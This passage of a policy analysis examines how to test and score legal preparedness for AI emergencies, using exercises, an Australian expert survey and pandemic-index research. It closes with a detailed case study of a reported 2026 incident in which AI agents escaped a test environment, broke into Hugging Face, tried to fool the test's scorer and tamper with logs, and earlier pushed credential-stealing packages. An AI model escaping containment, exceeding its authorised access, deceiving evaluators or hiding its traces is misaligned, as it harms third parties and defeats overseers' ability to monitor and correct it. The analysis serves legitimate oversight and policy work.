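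The Canadian exercise was further from existing law. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa with CIGI and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. They spent the day discussing how AI might develop by 2030, in scenarios ranging from a stall in progress to a superintelligent system that nobody can control. The aim was to explore possible futures, so participants did not have to manage an emergency hour by hour.

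Participants' recommendations included emergency plans, incident reporting with whistleblower protection, licensing of AI development, and "kill switches" for AI agents. One participant suggested designating some AI laboratories as critical infrastructure so that they could share information about national security. In a scenario where companies control superintelligent systems, some participants expected governments to try to take them over.

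CIGI's summary of the discussion does not record anyone asking whether Canadian law would allow such a takeover. The closest it comes to a test of existing law is one participant's question about whether current privacy legislation had left Canada in the right place. The workshop could have tested the Emergencies Act, which the government had used against protesters as recently as 2022. The workshop's list of laws that people would like to have is useful, but it does not replace finding out what existing laws can do.

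### What an exercise can establish

One exercise is enough to prove that a misunderstanding exists. If the official who would have to sign an order believes she has no authority to sign it, the analyst has found a problem. It is much harder to tell how common the problem is. Players' silence about a power is especially hard to interpret, because they may never have heard of it or may all take it for granted.

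Role play is better at revealing what officials do not know than what they would be afraid to do. A real official who orders a company to shut down a data centre may face a lawsuit, a hostile committee hearing and the end of a career, but a player in a two-hour exercise risks none of these. RAND's players were also free to act differently from anyone who had done the job. Exercises of this kind therefore probably understate how reluctant officials would be to use a legally doubtful power. The Social Distancing Law Project and Crimson Contagion had an advantage because many participants played their own roles, but those participants did not risk being sued either.

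None of these exercises had a control group. Nobody can say whether Crimson Contagion helped the participating states handle Covid-19 better, since they may already have differed from the other states. The officials in the legal consultation meetings read the legal assessment beforehand, so nobody can tell how much they learned from it and how much from the exercise.

RAND's plans for the series would make a better test fairly easy to arrange. Smith and colleagues propose running the same scenario again with ready-made plans for the players to criticise. The organisers could also give half the groups a short table of the relevant powers, like the one for the fictional British weekend, and the other half no table. If they assigned players to groups at random, they could compare how quickly each group produced an order, and have lawyers judge whether each order was lawful without knowing which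 group it came from. Four runs would be too few, because each group counts as a single result, but a series with hundreds of runs could be enough.

The players should also have to write the order down, naming the official giving it, the company receiving it and the section of the law that allows it. Someone else should play the company's lawyer and be free to refuse the order. In the Robot Insurgency runs, players thought the government would not regret isolating suspect data centres, whoever turned out to be behind the attack. A lawyer for one of the data centres would probably have asked which statute allowed it.

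## Turning findings into scores

By this stage an analyst has a long table of steps, statutes, grades and misunderstandings, which a minister is unlikely to read. The minister will want to know which gap to close first, whether the country is better prepared than it was two years ago, and how it compares with its neighbours. With a score, the analyst can answer such questions in a line. Officials and campaigners have scored pandemic preparedness since the 2000s, and some have started to do the same for AI.

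A score leaves out the reasoning behind it, so readers can't easily tell when it is wrong. Scoring validity is the degree to which a preparedness score measures what it claims to and predicts real performance. A valid score has to cover the right content, so counting statutes is not enough. Different people scoring the same law must also reach similar results, or the score mostly reflects who did the scoring. Finally, places with high scores should do better in a real emergency than similar places with low ones. This last requirement is the hardest to check because emergencies are rare, and a country that never faces one can keep a high score indefinitely without it being tested.

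### The Australian stress test

An early attempt to score AI gaps is the Australian AI Legislation Stress Test, which the charity Good Ancestors published on 19 August 2025. Ten days later the charity set out the results in a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025). It had surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law about five threats:

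- **Unreliable agent actions.** An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, does what its user wants but does it badly. For example, it reports the results of security tests that it never ran.
- **Unauthorised agent actions.** An agent competently does something its user did not intend, such as breaking into confidential databases to complete a piece of market research.
- **Open-weight misuse.** Someone downloads a model whose weights are public, strips out its safeguards and uses it to cause harm.
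- **Access to dangerous capabilities.** A model gives people without much expertise the help they need to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological or chemical weapon.
- **Loss of control.** This could happen, for instance, if a system copied or improved itself.

The experts judged whether current government measures were adequate for each threat. They then estimated how likely each threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, and how severe that harm would be. The threshold for moderate harm was about nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in economic cost.

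The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article by the survey's authors, explains that they used the method of the UK's national risk assessment. The likelihood terms match a scale used by British intelligence analysts, on which "likely or probable" means roughly 55% to 75%, according to the UK Government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*. The severity bands were "limited" (one to eight deaths), "moderate" (9 to 40), "significant" (41 to 200), "severe" (201 to 1,000) and "catastrophic" (more than 1,000). Each band also had a monetary equivalent, and the top one began at A$20 billion.

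| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or greater harm likely within five years | Harm would be significant or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The experts rated loss of control the least likely threat, but 54% put it in the catastrophic band, compared with 42% for access to dangerous capabilities, 17% for open-weight misuse and 9% for unauthorised actions. Their top priority was still access to dangerous capabilities, which the median expert thought 40% to 50% likely to cause at least moderate harm.

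The answers about likelihood and severity distinguish the threats quite well, but those about adequacy do not. The gap between 78% and 93% is about ten people out of 64, and a minister who saw only the adequacy column would conclude that everything was inadequate and have little idea where to begin.

### What the experts were judging

The experts rated "government measures", which could include money, staff, guidance and technical expertise as well as law. An expert who thought Australia's statutes were fine but nobody in government understood the technology could reasonably have answered "inadequate". But the press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), said most of the experts had found "current laws inadequate".

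The percentages therefore measure expert opinion and don't come from coding legal texts. *Introducing AGORA* describes an example of such coding, a database that opened in July 2024 with the full text of several hundred AI laws and similar documents, labeled by theme. A database like that doesn't show whether a law would work in an emergency, but anyone who doubts an entry can look up the document, whereas readers can't look up the reasons behind the 78% figure.

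The survey team did identify one gap that tracing a scenario through the statutes would also find. It wrote in The Strategist that Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers AI infrastructure only if it serves the government or other critical infrastructure. An emergency at a data centre that serves neither might therefore fall outside the Act. A lawyer can check this claim in an afternoon, and a drafter could fix the gap. The claim is more useful than the survey figures and doesn't depend on them.

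Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (April 2026) quotes the 78% to 93% range in support of wider powers for ministers to give directions under the same Act. The range is weak support for that, because it would fit equally well with a need for more engineers or a completely different statute. The submission's better argument is that a minister can't decide whether an AI product threatens national security without facts that its developer has no duty to provide. This gap is a missing power to require information, and one competent lawyer could establish it as well as 64 experts could.

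Opinion is still useful, because there have been few AI emergencies to learn from and people who work in a field often know about weaknesses that can't be found by reading the statutes. If most of the 64 had said that existing measures were adequate, that would have been surprising and a good reason for Parliament to wait.

### Who the experts were

According to Australians for AI Safety, the experts came from "top universities, law firms and AI labs". The press release leaves out how Good Ancestors chose them and how many people it asked. If half of all qualified Australians thought current measures were inadequate, and those people were four times as likely as the others to accept an invitation to a survey about AI threats, 80% of the respondents would say "inadequate". Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but a reader would need the invitation list and the response rate to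 rule it out.

The survey's sponsor, Good Ancestors, also had a policy position. It describes itself as helping to organise Australians for AI Safety, the campaign that issued the press release. The *Australian AI Policy White Paper* had already called for an Australian AI Safety Institute, and Greg Sadler, the charity's chief executive and the survey's lead author, argued for one in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*. The press release also said that an Australian AI Act was best placed to make developers assess their models. None of this was secret, and often only people who worry about a risk are willing to pay to study it. But the same organisation wrote the questions, picked the five threats (with the selection problems discussed earlier), gathered the experts and drew the policy conclusions.

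The authors wrote in The Strategist that their method, threat definitions and scenarios were available to regulators and security agencies. Offering to let others repeat the work is the right response to such doubts. A good replication would come from a body with no stake in the answer, such as an audit office. It would draw experts at random from a published list and report how many declined to take part. It would ask about particular powers, such as "Could the minister order this company to stop this service by tonight, and under which section?", rather than whether measures are adequate, and would let experts say they don't know.

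A gap analysis could also borrow the Delphi method from a larger study of AI risks, which MIT Sloan reports drew on 272 international experts. In a Delphi exercise, people give ratings anonymously, see how others reasoned, and may then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the exercise ran for three rounds in late 2025. The procedure exposes careless answers and reduces the pressure to conform, but it can't correct for an unbalanced panel.

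Question wording also needs testing. In a survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording. That 13-point difference is nearly as large as the spread in the Australian adequacy ratings.

### Borrowing a scale from Britain

Under the British method, described in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, estimate the chance of that scenario, and then score its impact. The Australian experts instead estimated the chance of any harm above a fairly low threshold and then, separately, how bad the harm would be. For access to dangerous capabilities, the typical answers were a 40% to 50% chance and "severe" harm. The 40% to 50% covers all harm above the threshold, so the chance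 of severe harm could be lower. If only half of the harmful events reached the severe band, it would be 20% to 25%.

The British also use different periods for different risks, with two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and five for others. The Australian survey used five years throughout. A threat with a 45% chance of occurring within five years has about a 21% chance of occurring within two, if the chance stays constant over time. On the British scale, this would move a malicious threat out of the top likelihood class, which begins at 25%. The authors wrote in The Strategist that all five AI threats exceeded traditional risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport, without mentioning an adjustment for the shorter period.

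The British and Australian scales also label their levels differently. A British document in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) names the lowest four levels of impact minor, limited, moderate and significant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" event in Britain can cause up to 200 deaths. In the Australian survey, "moderate" stops at 40 deaths, and an event with 200 deaths is "significant". Comparing the labels instead of the death tolls therefore makes the Australian threats look one level worse.

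The scale's highest band, catastrophic, begins at just over 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, so it does not distinguish between death tolls above that threshold. The authors judged loss of control comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. In the British pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, for a total of roughly 840,000 deaths. The comparison may therefore mean only that both events would cause more than 1,000 deaths.

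The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model breached an Australian government website that year. The breach clearly fits the survey's category of unauthorised agent actions, and it happened within about a year of the survey. But it counts towards the experts' five-year forecast, which runs until 2030, only if the harm reached the moderate threshold.

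### Scoring plans for influenza

American officials had encountered most of these problems by 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) describes how analysts reviewed a pandemic plan from each state and the District of Columbia using 66 yes-or-no questions. For each question, they judged whether the plan substantively discussed an activity, such as quarantine or vaccine distribution.

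The documents were hard to compare. Fourteen were drafts, 13 were formally adopted plans, and some states had released only a summary. A state might have dealt with mass deaths in a general emergency plan that the analysts never saw. The analysts also gave every question the same weight and admitted that their judgments were "inherently subjective". The Service declined to grade or rank the states for these reasons and because no standards existed for doing so.

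For the U.S. Government's *Assessment of States' Operating Plans to Combat Pandemic Influenza* (2009), federal departments graded the plans of 56 states and territories, including the District of Columbia. Reviewers gave each planned activity from 0 points, if the plan did not address it, to 3, if the plan was complete and ready to use. They then added up the points under each objective and turned the total into a percentage. A state with 12 points out of 15 had 80%, which meant "A Few Major Gaps". The top grade, "No Major Gaps", needed 85%, and anything below 50% was "Inadequate Preparedness".

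The reviewers rated 54 of the 56 submissions inadequate on keeping state agencies running and found many major gaps in the other two. On disease surveillance and laboratories, 38 had no major gaps. The reviewers doubted some of the low grades. They thought the states were better prepared to keep their agencies running than the paperwork suggested, because poor communication between departments had weakened many submissions. They also pointed out that a government that can't coordinate its answers to a questionnaire may not coordinate well in a pandemic either. Some surveillance plans had the opposite problem, repeating the wording of the federal guidance without any steps to carry it out.

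A separate rating for operational readiness depended on the share of objectives for which a state sent evidence that it had tested its response in some way. Half was enough for the top grade, "Substantial Evidence of Operational Readiness", which 36 of the 56 received. Georgia was one of them, although its plans were inadequate on 16 of the 26 objectives that had their own grade or exemption. The U.S. Government warned that a high readiness score did not mean a state was prepared, only that it was taking steps to make its plan work. The warning is sensible, but the label contradicts it, and people are more likely to remember the label.

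Only one of the 56, the Northern Mariana Islands, had a grade for agricultural emergencies. The Department of Agriculture had sent nearly all its reviewers to help with that year's hurricanes and floods.

Trust for America's Health, a public health advocacy group, had for several years been publishing report cards that graded states against criteria it had developed itself. The 2006 edition found that four states did not test for influenza all year round. Recent editions have included a purely legal indicator, whether a state has joined the Nurse Licensure Compact, which lets nurses licensed in one member state work in the others. Scorers will rarely disagree about this, because a state has either joined or not. But the indicator covers only one way to bring in out-of-state nurses. In the 35 states where a governor can suspend statutes in an emergency, a hospital might get them without the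 compact.

### The index that put America first

The World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation scores whole countries on a long list of indicators, from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). A government that volunteers first assesses itself, then a team of outside experts visits and agrees the scores. The first edition, from 2016, had two indicators about law and policy. One was whether a country's legislation was sufficient to carry out the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the spread of disease. The other was whether the country had aligned its own laws and administrative arrangements with the treaty. A government could score well on both without knowing who has the legal authority to take a specific action, such as closing a school at a weekend.

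The Global Health Security Index scores countries using public documents, so it does not need a government's cooperation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the first edition in October 2019. They answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries and gave each a score out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Covid-19 reached both countries within months, and more than a million Americans died of it.

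Two countries are too few to judge the index by. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) ranked the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, by measures such as deaths and testing in the early months of the pandemic. Compared with this ranking, the index had overrated some high-scoring countries and underrated some lower-scoring ones.

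Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) tested the index and the Joint External Evaluation together. The two agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be perfect), but neither was much use for predicting deaths per million people up to July 2020. The correlations with deaths were 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation, so countries with better scores tended, if anything, to report more deaths. After adjusting for the share of people aged 65 or over, neither score was a significant predictor. This shows that two scores can support each other and still both fail to predict the outcome.

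However, these early studies had a serious weakness. Rich countries tend to have high scores, old populations and good records of causes of death. Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and a country that barely tests will report few deaths. Both facts would make a well-prepared country look bad.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for this in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number, which do not depend on Covid-19 being diagnosed. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the same rate as in a reference country. After allowing for national income, they found that higher index scores went with lower ratios (regression coefficient −0.21, 95% confidence interval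 −0.35 to −0.08).

This evidence is better than that of the early studies, and it supports the opposite conclusion. But the result did not hold when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported Covid-19 deaths. Two of the researchers, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, had also helped to lead the work on the index. The index probably contains some information about how countries will fare that crude comparisons hid, but this information seems far too weak to justify confidence in any one country's rank.

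There is almost no evidence on law alone, and none of these studies tested domestic emergency powers separately. The closest measure is the index's category for international commitments, which Ledesma and colleagues found was associated with lower death ratios (−0.17). But that category mixes treaties and reporting duties with finance, and it does not cover domestic powers such as a health minister's authority to close a factory. The strongest association (−0.30) was with the category for a country's general risk environment, which includes political and social conditions. This would be consistent with good government mattering more than any particular statute, though a correlation between countries can't establish that. An AI legal score would therefore start with no direct evidence that such scores predict anything.

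### Do two lawyers agree?

Agreement between scorers is much easier to test because it doesn't require an emergency, but it can't be assumed. In CEDA's *AI regulation in Australia*, the Actuaries Institute objected to a proposed Australian test for high-risk AI partly because trained practitioners with the same information might reach different conclusions about likelihood or severity.

Suppose two lawyers separately examine 20 powers against the same scenario and decide whether each power leaves a gap. They agree that 12 powers leave a gap and four do not. They disagree about the other four, with each lawyer finding a gap in two of them.

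| | Lawyer B: gap | Lawyer B: no gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: gap | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Lawyer A: no gap | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%, which sounds good. But each lawyer found a gap 70% of the time, so they would often have agreed by luck. If both had written "gap" on 14 powers chosen at random, they would have matched on 0.7 × 0.7 of the powers as gaps and 0.3 × 0.3 as non-gaps, for a total of 58%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

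κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The lawyers achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. This counts as "moderate" on a commonly used scale, although the scale's boundaries are arbitrary. The figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 20 powers, with a rough 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.9.

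Kappa will be low in an area where nearly every power is defective, even if the lawyers rarely disagree. If the lawyers had agreed on 15 gaps and one non-gap, and split the other four as before, raw agreement would still be 80% but kappa would drop to about 0.22. If they had agreed on eight gaps and eight non-gaps, kappa would be 0.60. It is best to publish the whole table, which takes up four lines.

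The four disagreements are usually more useful than the statistic. The lawyers may have read a term differently, such as "cloud computing" in the British network regulations. They may have imagined different facts, in which case the scenario needs another sentence. Or one of them may count a slow power as a gap while the other doesn't, which better instructions would fix. If they still disagree after these problems are resolved, the power is "arguable" under the grading rule described earlier. Even when they agree, they may be wrong, since two lawyers from the same health department could share a mistake about its powers.

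### A scoring sheet for AI

A defensible scoring sheet would score one step in one scenario at a time. The example below uses the fictional British weekend, and the two lawyers' grades are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Step and deadline | End the agent's access to the model by hour 12 |
| Official and law | A senior minister, through emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 |
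| Grade against British users | Lawyer A: arguable. Lawyer B: arguable, since no minister has used Part 2 |
| Grade against the US developer | Lawyer A: arguable. Lawyer B: absent |
| Facts needed first | Which accounts the agent has opened |
| Time to a binding order | Unknown until someone times an exercise |
| Kind of evidence | Reading of the Act only |
| If it is a false alarm | Other customers lose a working service |
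| Date of the law | 5 December 2026 |

Recording the kind of evidence keeps a power that exists only on paper from looking as good as one that officials have used. The entry could range from a reading of the statute, to an exercise with the officials concerned, to use in a real emergency. The Cabinet Office similarly attaches a confidence rating to each of its scores, based partly on the quality of the evidence, and has outside experts challenge them.

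The likelihood and severity of the scenario belong on a separate sheet. They help a minister decide which scenario to worry about, but they don't affect whether a legal power exists, and lawyers are rarely the best people to estimate them.

Adding up the entries is risky. If a response needs four steps and a country scores 3, 3, 3 and 0 on the 2009 American scale, its total is 75%, rated "A Few Major Gaps", although the missing step may cause the whole response to fail. It is safer to report how many steps officials could lawfully complete in time and to name any they could not. In this example, they could complete three of the four steps, but not the shutdown order.

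*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) also does not calculate a total score. It uses Australia to try out a set of indicators of how well a society could withstand AI-related attacks, drawing partly on the Global Health Security Index. The main difficulty was that, without a defined ideal or comparable scores for other countries, the researchers could not tell whether Australia's results were good enough. A scenario partly solves this problem because it sets deadlines. If an order is needed by hour 12 and arrives at hour 20, it is too late, regardless of what other countries can do.

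The scorers should also make forecasts. Beside each step, they could write the probability that officials would issue a lawful order by the deadline, and publish it before the next exercise. Suppose they write 30%. The squared error is 0.3², or 0.09, if the officials fail, and 0.7², or 0.49, if they succeed. The Brier score is the average of these errors over many steps, and lower is better. Scorers who wrote 50% every time would get 0.25, so a team that can't beat 0.25 shouldn't be telling ministers how prepared they are.

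## Checking the findings against a real incident

Exercises can test such forecasts, but the participants know that nothing is at stake. A real event is a better test, and one happened in July 2026, after several legislatures had passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents.

During an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, agents running on two of the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of these agents ran on a research model that the company never meant to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released publicly on 9 July. Between 10 and 13 July, without being told to, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The incident caused no injuries.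 Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked the activity to the breach the next day, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant.

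### California's definition

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier AI laws in force at the time. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not take effect until January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically.

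California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The bill defines four categories of critical safety incident.

| Category | Harm required | Did the breach qualify? |
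|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out without authority | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A "catastrophic risk" comes about | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but there are other conditions | Doubtful |

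Most people would call the July breach a loss of control, but SB 53 does not require a developer to report a loss of control on its own until somebody is injured. The same applies to theft, so if a foreign government copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to tell California unless the theft led to an injury.

The remaining category, deception, applies only when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

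When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They found that agents had spent days trying to trick the test's scorer into accepting answers obtained by cheating, and had tried to tamper with logs. This makes deception much easier to argue. OpenAI's lawyers could still reply that the agents were deceiving a scoring program, which is not obviously part of the company's "controls or monitoring".

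Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED reads it as expressly exempting the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in that sentence means deceiving the developer.

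Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But OpenAI has called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed, and a state lawyer could cite that against the company. The developer also has to judge the risk before it reports, though often it could do so properly only after the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. Under the grading rule described earlier, the duty to report this breach is arguable, and the best argument against it is that the breach may not have posed a catastrophic risk.

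SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that public data do not confirm whether the internal research model passed that threshold. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which may suggest that it did.

### The emergency office's testimony

At a joint hearing of two California Assembly committees on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, whether any reports had come in under SB 53. Snow answered that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He had already told the committees that the state knew about this and similar incidents through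 voluntary disclosure, not through any legal duty.

This is the closest thing to an official reading of the law, but it is not a reasoned one. Snow did not mention the deception category. He was agreeing with a point Bauer-Kahan had made earlier, and her list of the thresholds left that category out. The hearing's background paper, California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also omits it, describing reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Snow also spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, so he could not have considered the evidence of log tampering.

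Bauer-Kahan also said, wrongly, that a loss of control had to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage, when one injury is enough. A press release from the office of California state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, says that SB 53 requires reports of "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". That is much broader than the enacted text, though the release may describe an earlier draft. Jacobson and colleagues found health officials working from similar impressions of the law in 2012, but in California the people who were mistaken included some who had made the law.

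If OpenAI had been required to report the incident and the 15 days ran from 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. The report would have needed to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a "short and plain" description, and whether the model was in internal use. Bauer-Kahan said the state would probably learn more from the companies' voluntary disclosures.

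A report in June might have been far more useful. No law could have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face breach before the company knew about it, but a duty to report near misses could have covered what its team saw in late May. Even that is uncertain, since a company cannot report a near miss that its leaders have not recognised as one. Under SB 53, large developers also send the emergency office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

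Relying on voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI set the terms. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR and Redwood agreed to look at only 18 days of activity and not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated the breach. It is therefore still unclear what OpenAI's managers knew in May, and SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to demand an answer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did open an investigation, but under general powers that do not depend on SB 53 and that an analyst who read only that statute would have missed.

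### The European definition

Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. This duty had applied since August 2025, but the law firm HSF Kramer notes that the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. A developer that did not report an incident in July therefore faced no immediate penalty.

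The Institute for Law & AI traces the main difficulty to the way the Act was written. The first drafts dealt with AI systems, meaning products built for some use. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added rules for the underlying models but did not adapt the definition of a serious incident. It still refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

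- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Only harm to property plausibly fits the breach, because Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law and nothing made public suggests a serious enough violation of fundamental rights. But "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. On that reading, there was no duty to report.

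The Commission's guidelines offer a way around this. They treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and give cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as examples. The institute argues that the word "self" shows that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This argument is a little weak, because a model that copies out its own weights is still what has been compromised. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, provides better support. It calls for a report if a model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach, without specifying whose systems must be breached. A simpler argument is that the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which might count as a breach of the model's infrastructure even if the attack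 on Hugging Face did not. Neither document binds a court, since the guidelines give only the Commission's interpretation and the code is voluntary.

The other difficulty is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release its research model. The incident may still fall within the Act because GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available by the time the agents reached Hugging Face, and a model need only have contributed indirectly. The institute argues that once Sol's role had brought the incident within the Act, a report that left out the research model would hardly have contained the "relevant information" the Act requires. An identical breach by unreleased models alone would be much harder to bring within the Act.

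| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force in July 2026 | Yes | Yes, but not yet enforceable by the Commission |
| Harm to property | Over $1 billion, to tangible or intangible property | "Serious" harm, probably to physical objects only |
| Way to cover an incident without such harm | Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | The Commission's reading on cybersecurity breaches |
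| Unreleased models | Covered if trained with enough computing power | Doubtful unless a model on the EU market is also involved |
| Outcome | No duty to report, according to the emergency office | OpenAI reported it |

OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. A company may report because it thinks it must, because it wants to be on good terms with a regulator, or because the news is already out, so the report alone doesn't show that the European law worked and the Californian one failed. A second incident makes that conclusion less likely. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported its agents' breach of an Australian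 government health portal in June. The institute thinks the uncertain definition may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that no model on the EU market took part in the RubyGems incident.

The first public warning came from the victim. HSF Kramer points out that a victim's duty to report a breach does not depend on whether the attacker is human. Under EU and British data protection law, for example, an organisation that loses personal data generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. An analyst studying how a government might learn of an escaped model should therefore trace the reporting duties of the companies the model might attack as well as those of its developer.

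### Had anyone noticed beforehand?

The clearest warning from 2025 is in the California legislature's own papers. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 11 September, lists 13 ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. One limited some categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Others removed independent audits and excluded models below the computing threshold. People raised both of these issues again after the breach.

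So the legislature knew that the harm requirement was a concession. The list does not describe the kinds of event it would exclude, and nobody had much time to identify them. The amendments dated from 5 September, and the analysis warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. At the hearing on 11 September, the committee allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

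Other descriptions from the time made the law sound like an early-warning system. According to the bill's findings, timely reports let the government respond if dangerous new capabilities emerge. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explained that governments need to hear about critical incidents so they can step in before these become catastrophes. A category that requires a death or an injury is poorly suited to early warning, and anyone comparing the findings with the definition could have seen this.

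The European Commission had already noticed the gap. In guidelines published in July 2025, a year before the breach, it added cybersecurity breaches, which would have been unnecessary if the Act's definition had clearly covered them. The Commission was filling the gap as far as it could without new legislation.

None of these warnings came from scenario-based analysis. Wasil and colleagues found a similar flaw in President Biden's executive order in 2024, but no study published before July 2026 appears to have tested SB 53 against a scenario in which agents escape a test environment. Someone who compared the scenario "the agents break into another company, take some data and injure nobody" with the four categories would have ruled out three of them within minutes.

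It is less certain that anyone would have chosen that scenario in 2025. By April 2026 the idea was hardly obscure. KQED reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had by then escaped from a sealed-off test system when a researcher dared it to. An analyst would still have had three months to find the gap before it mattered.

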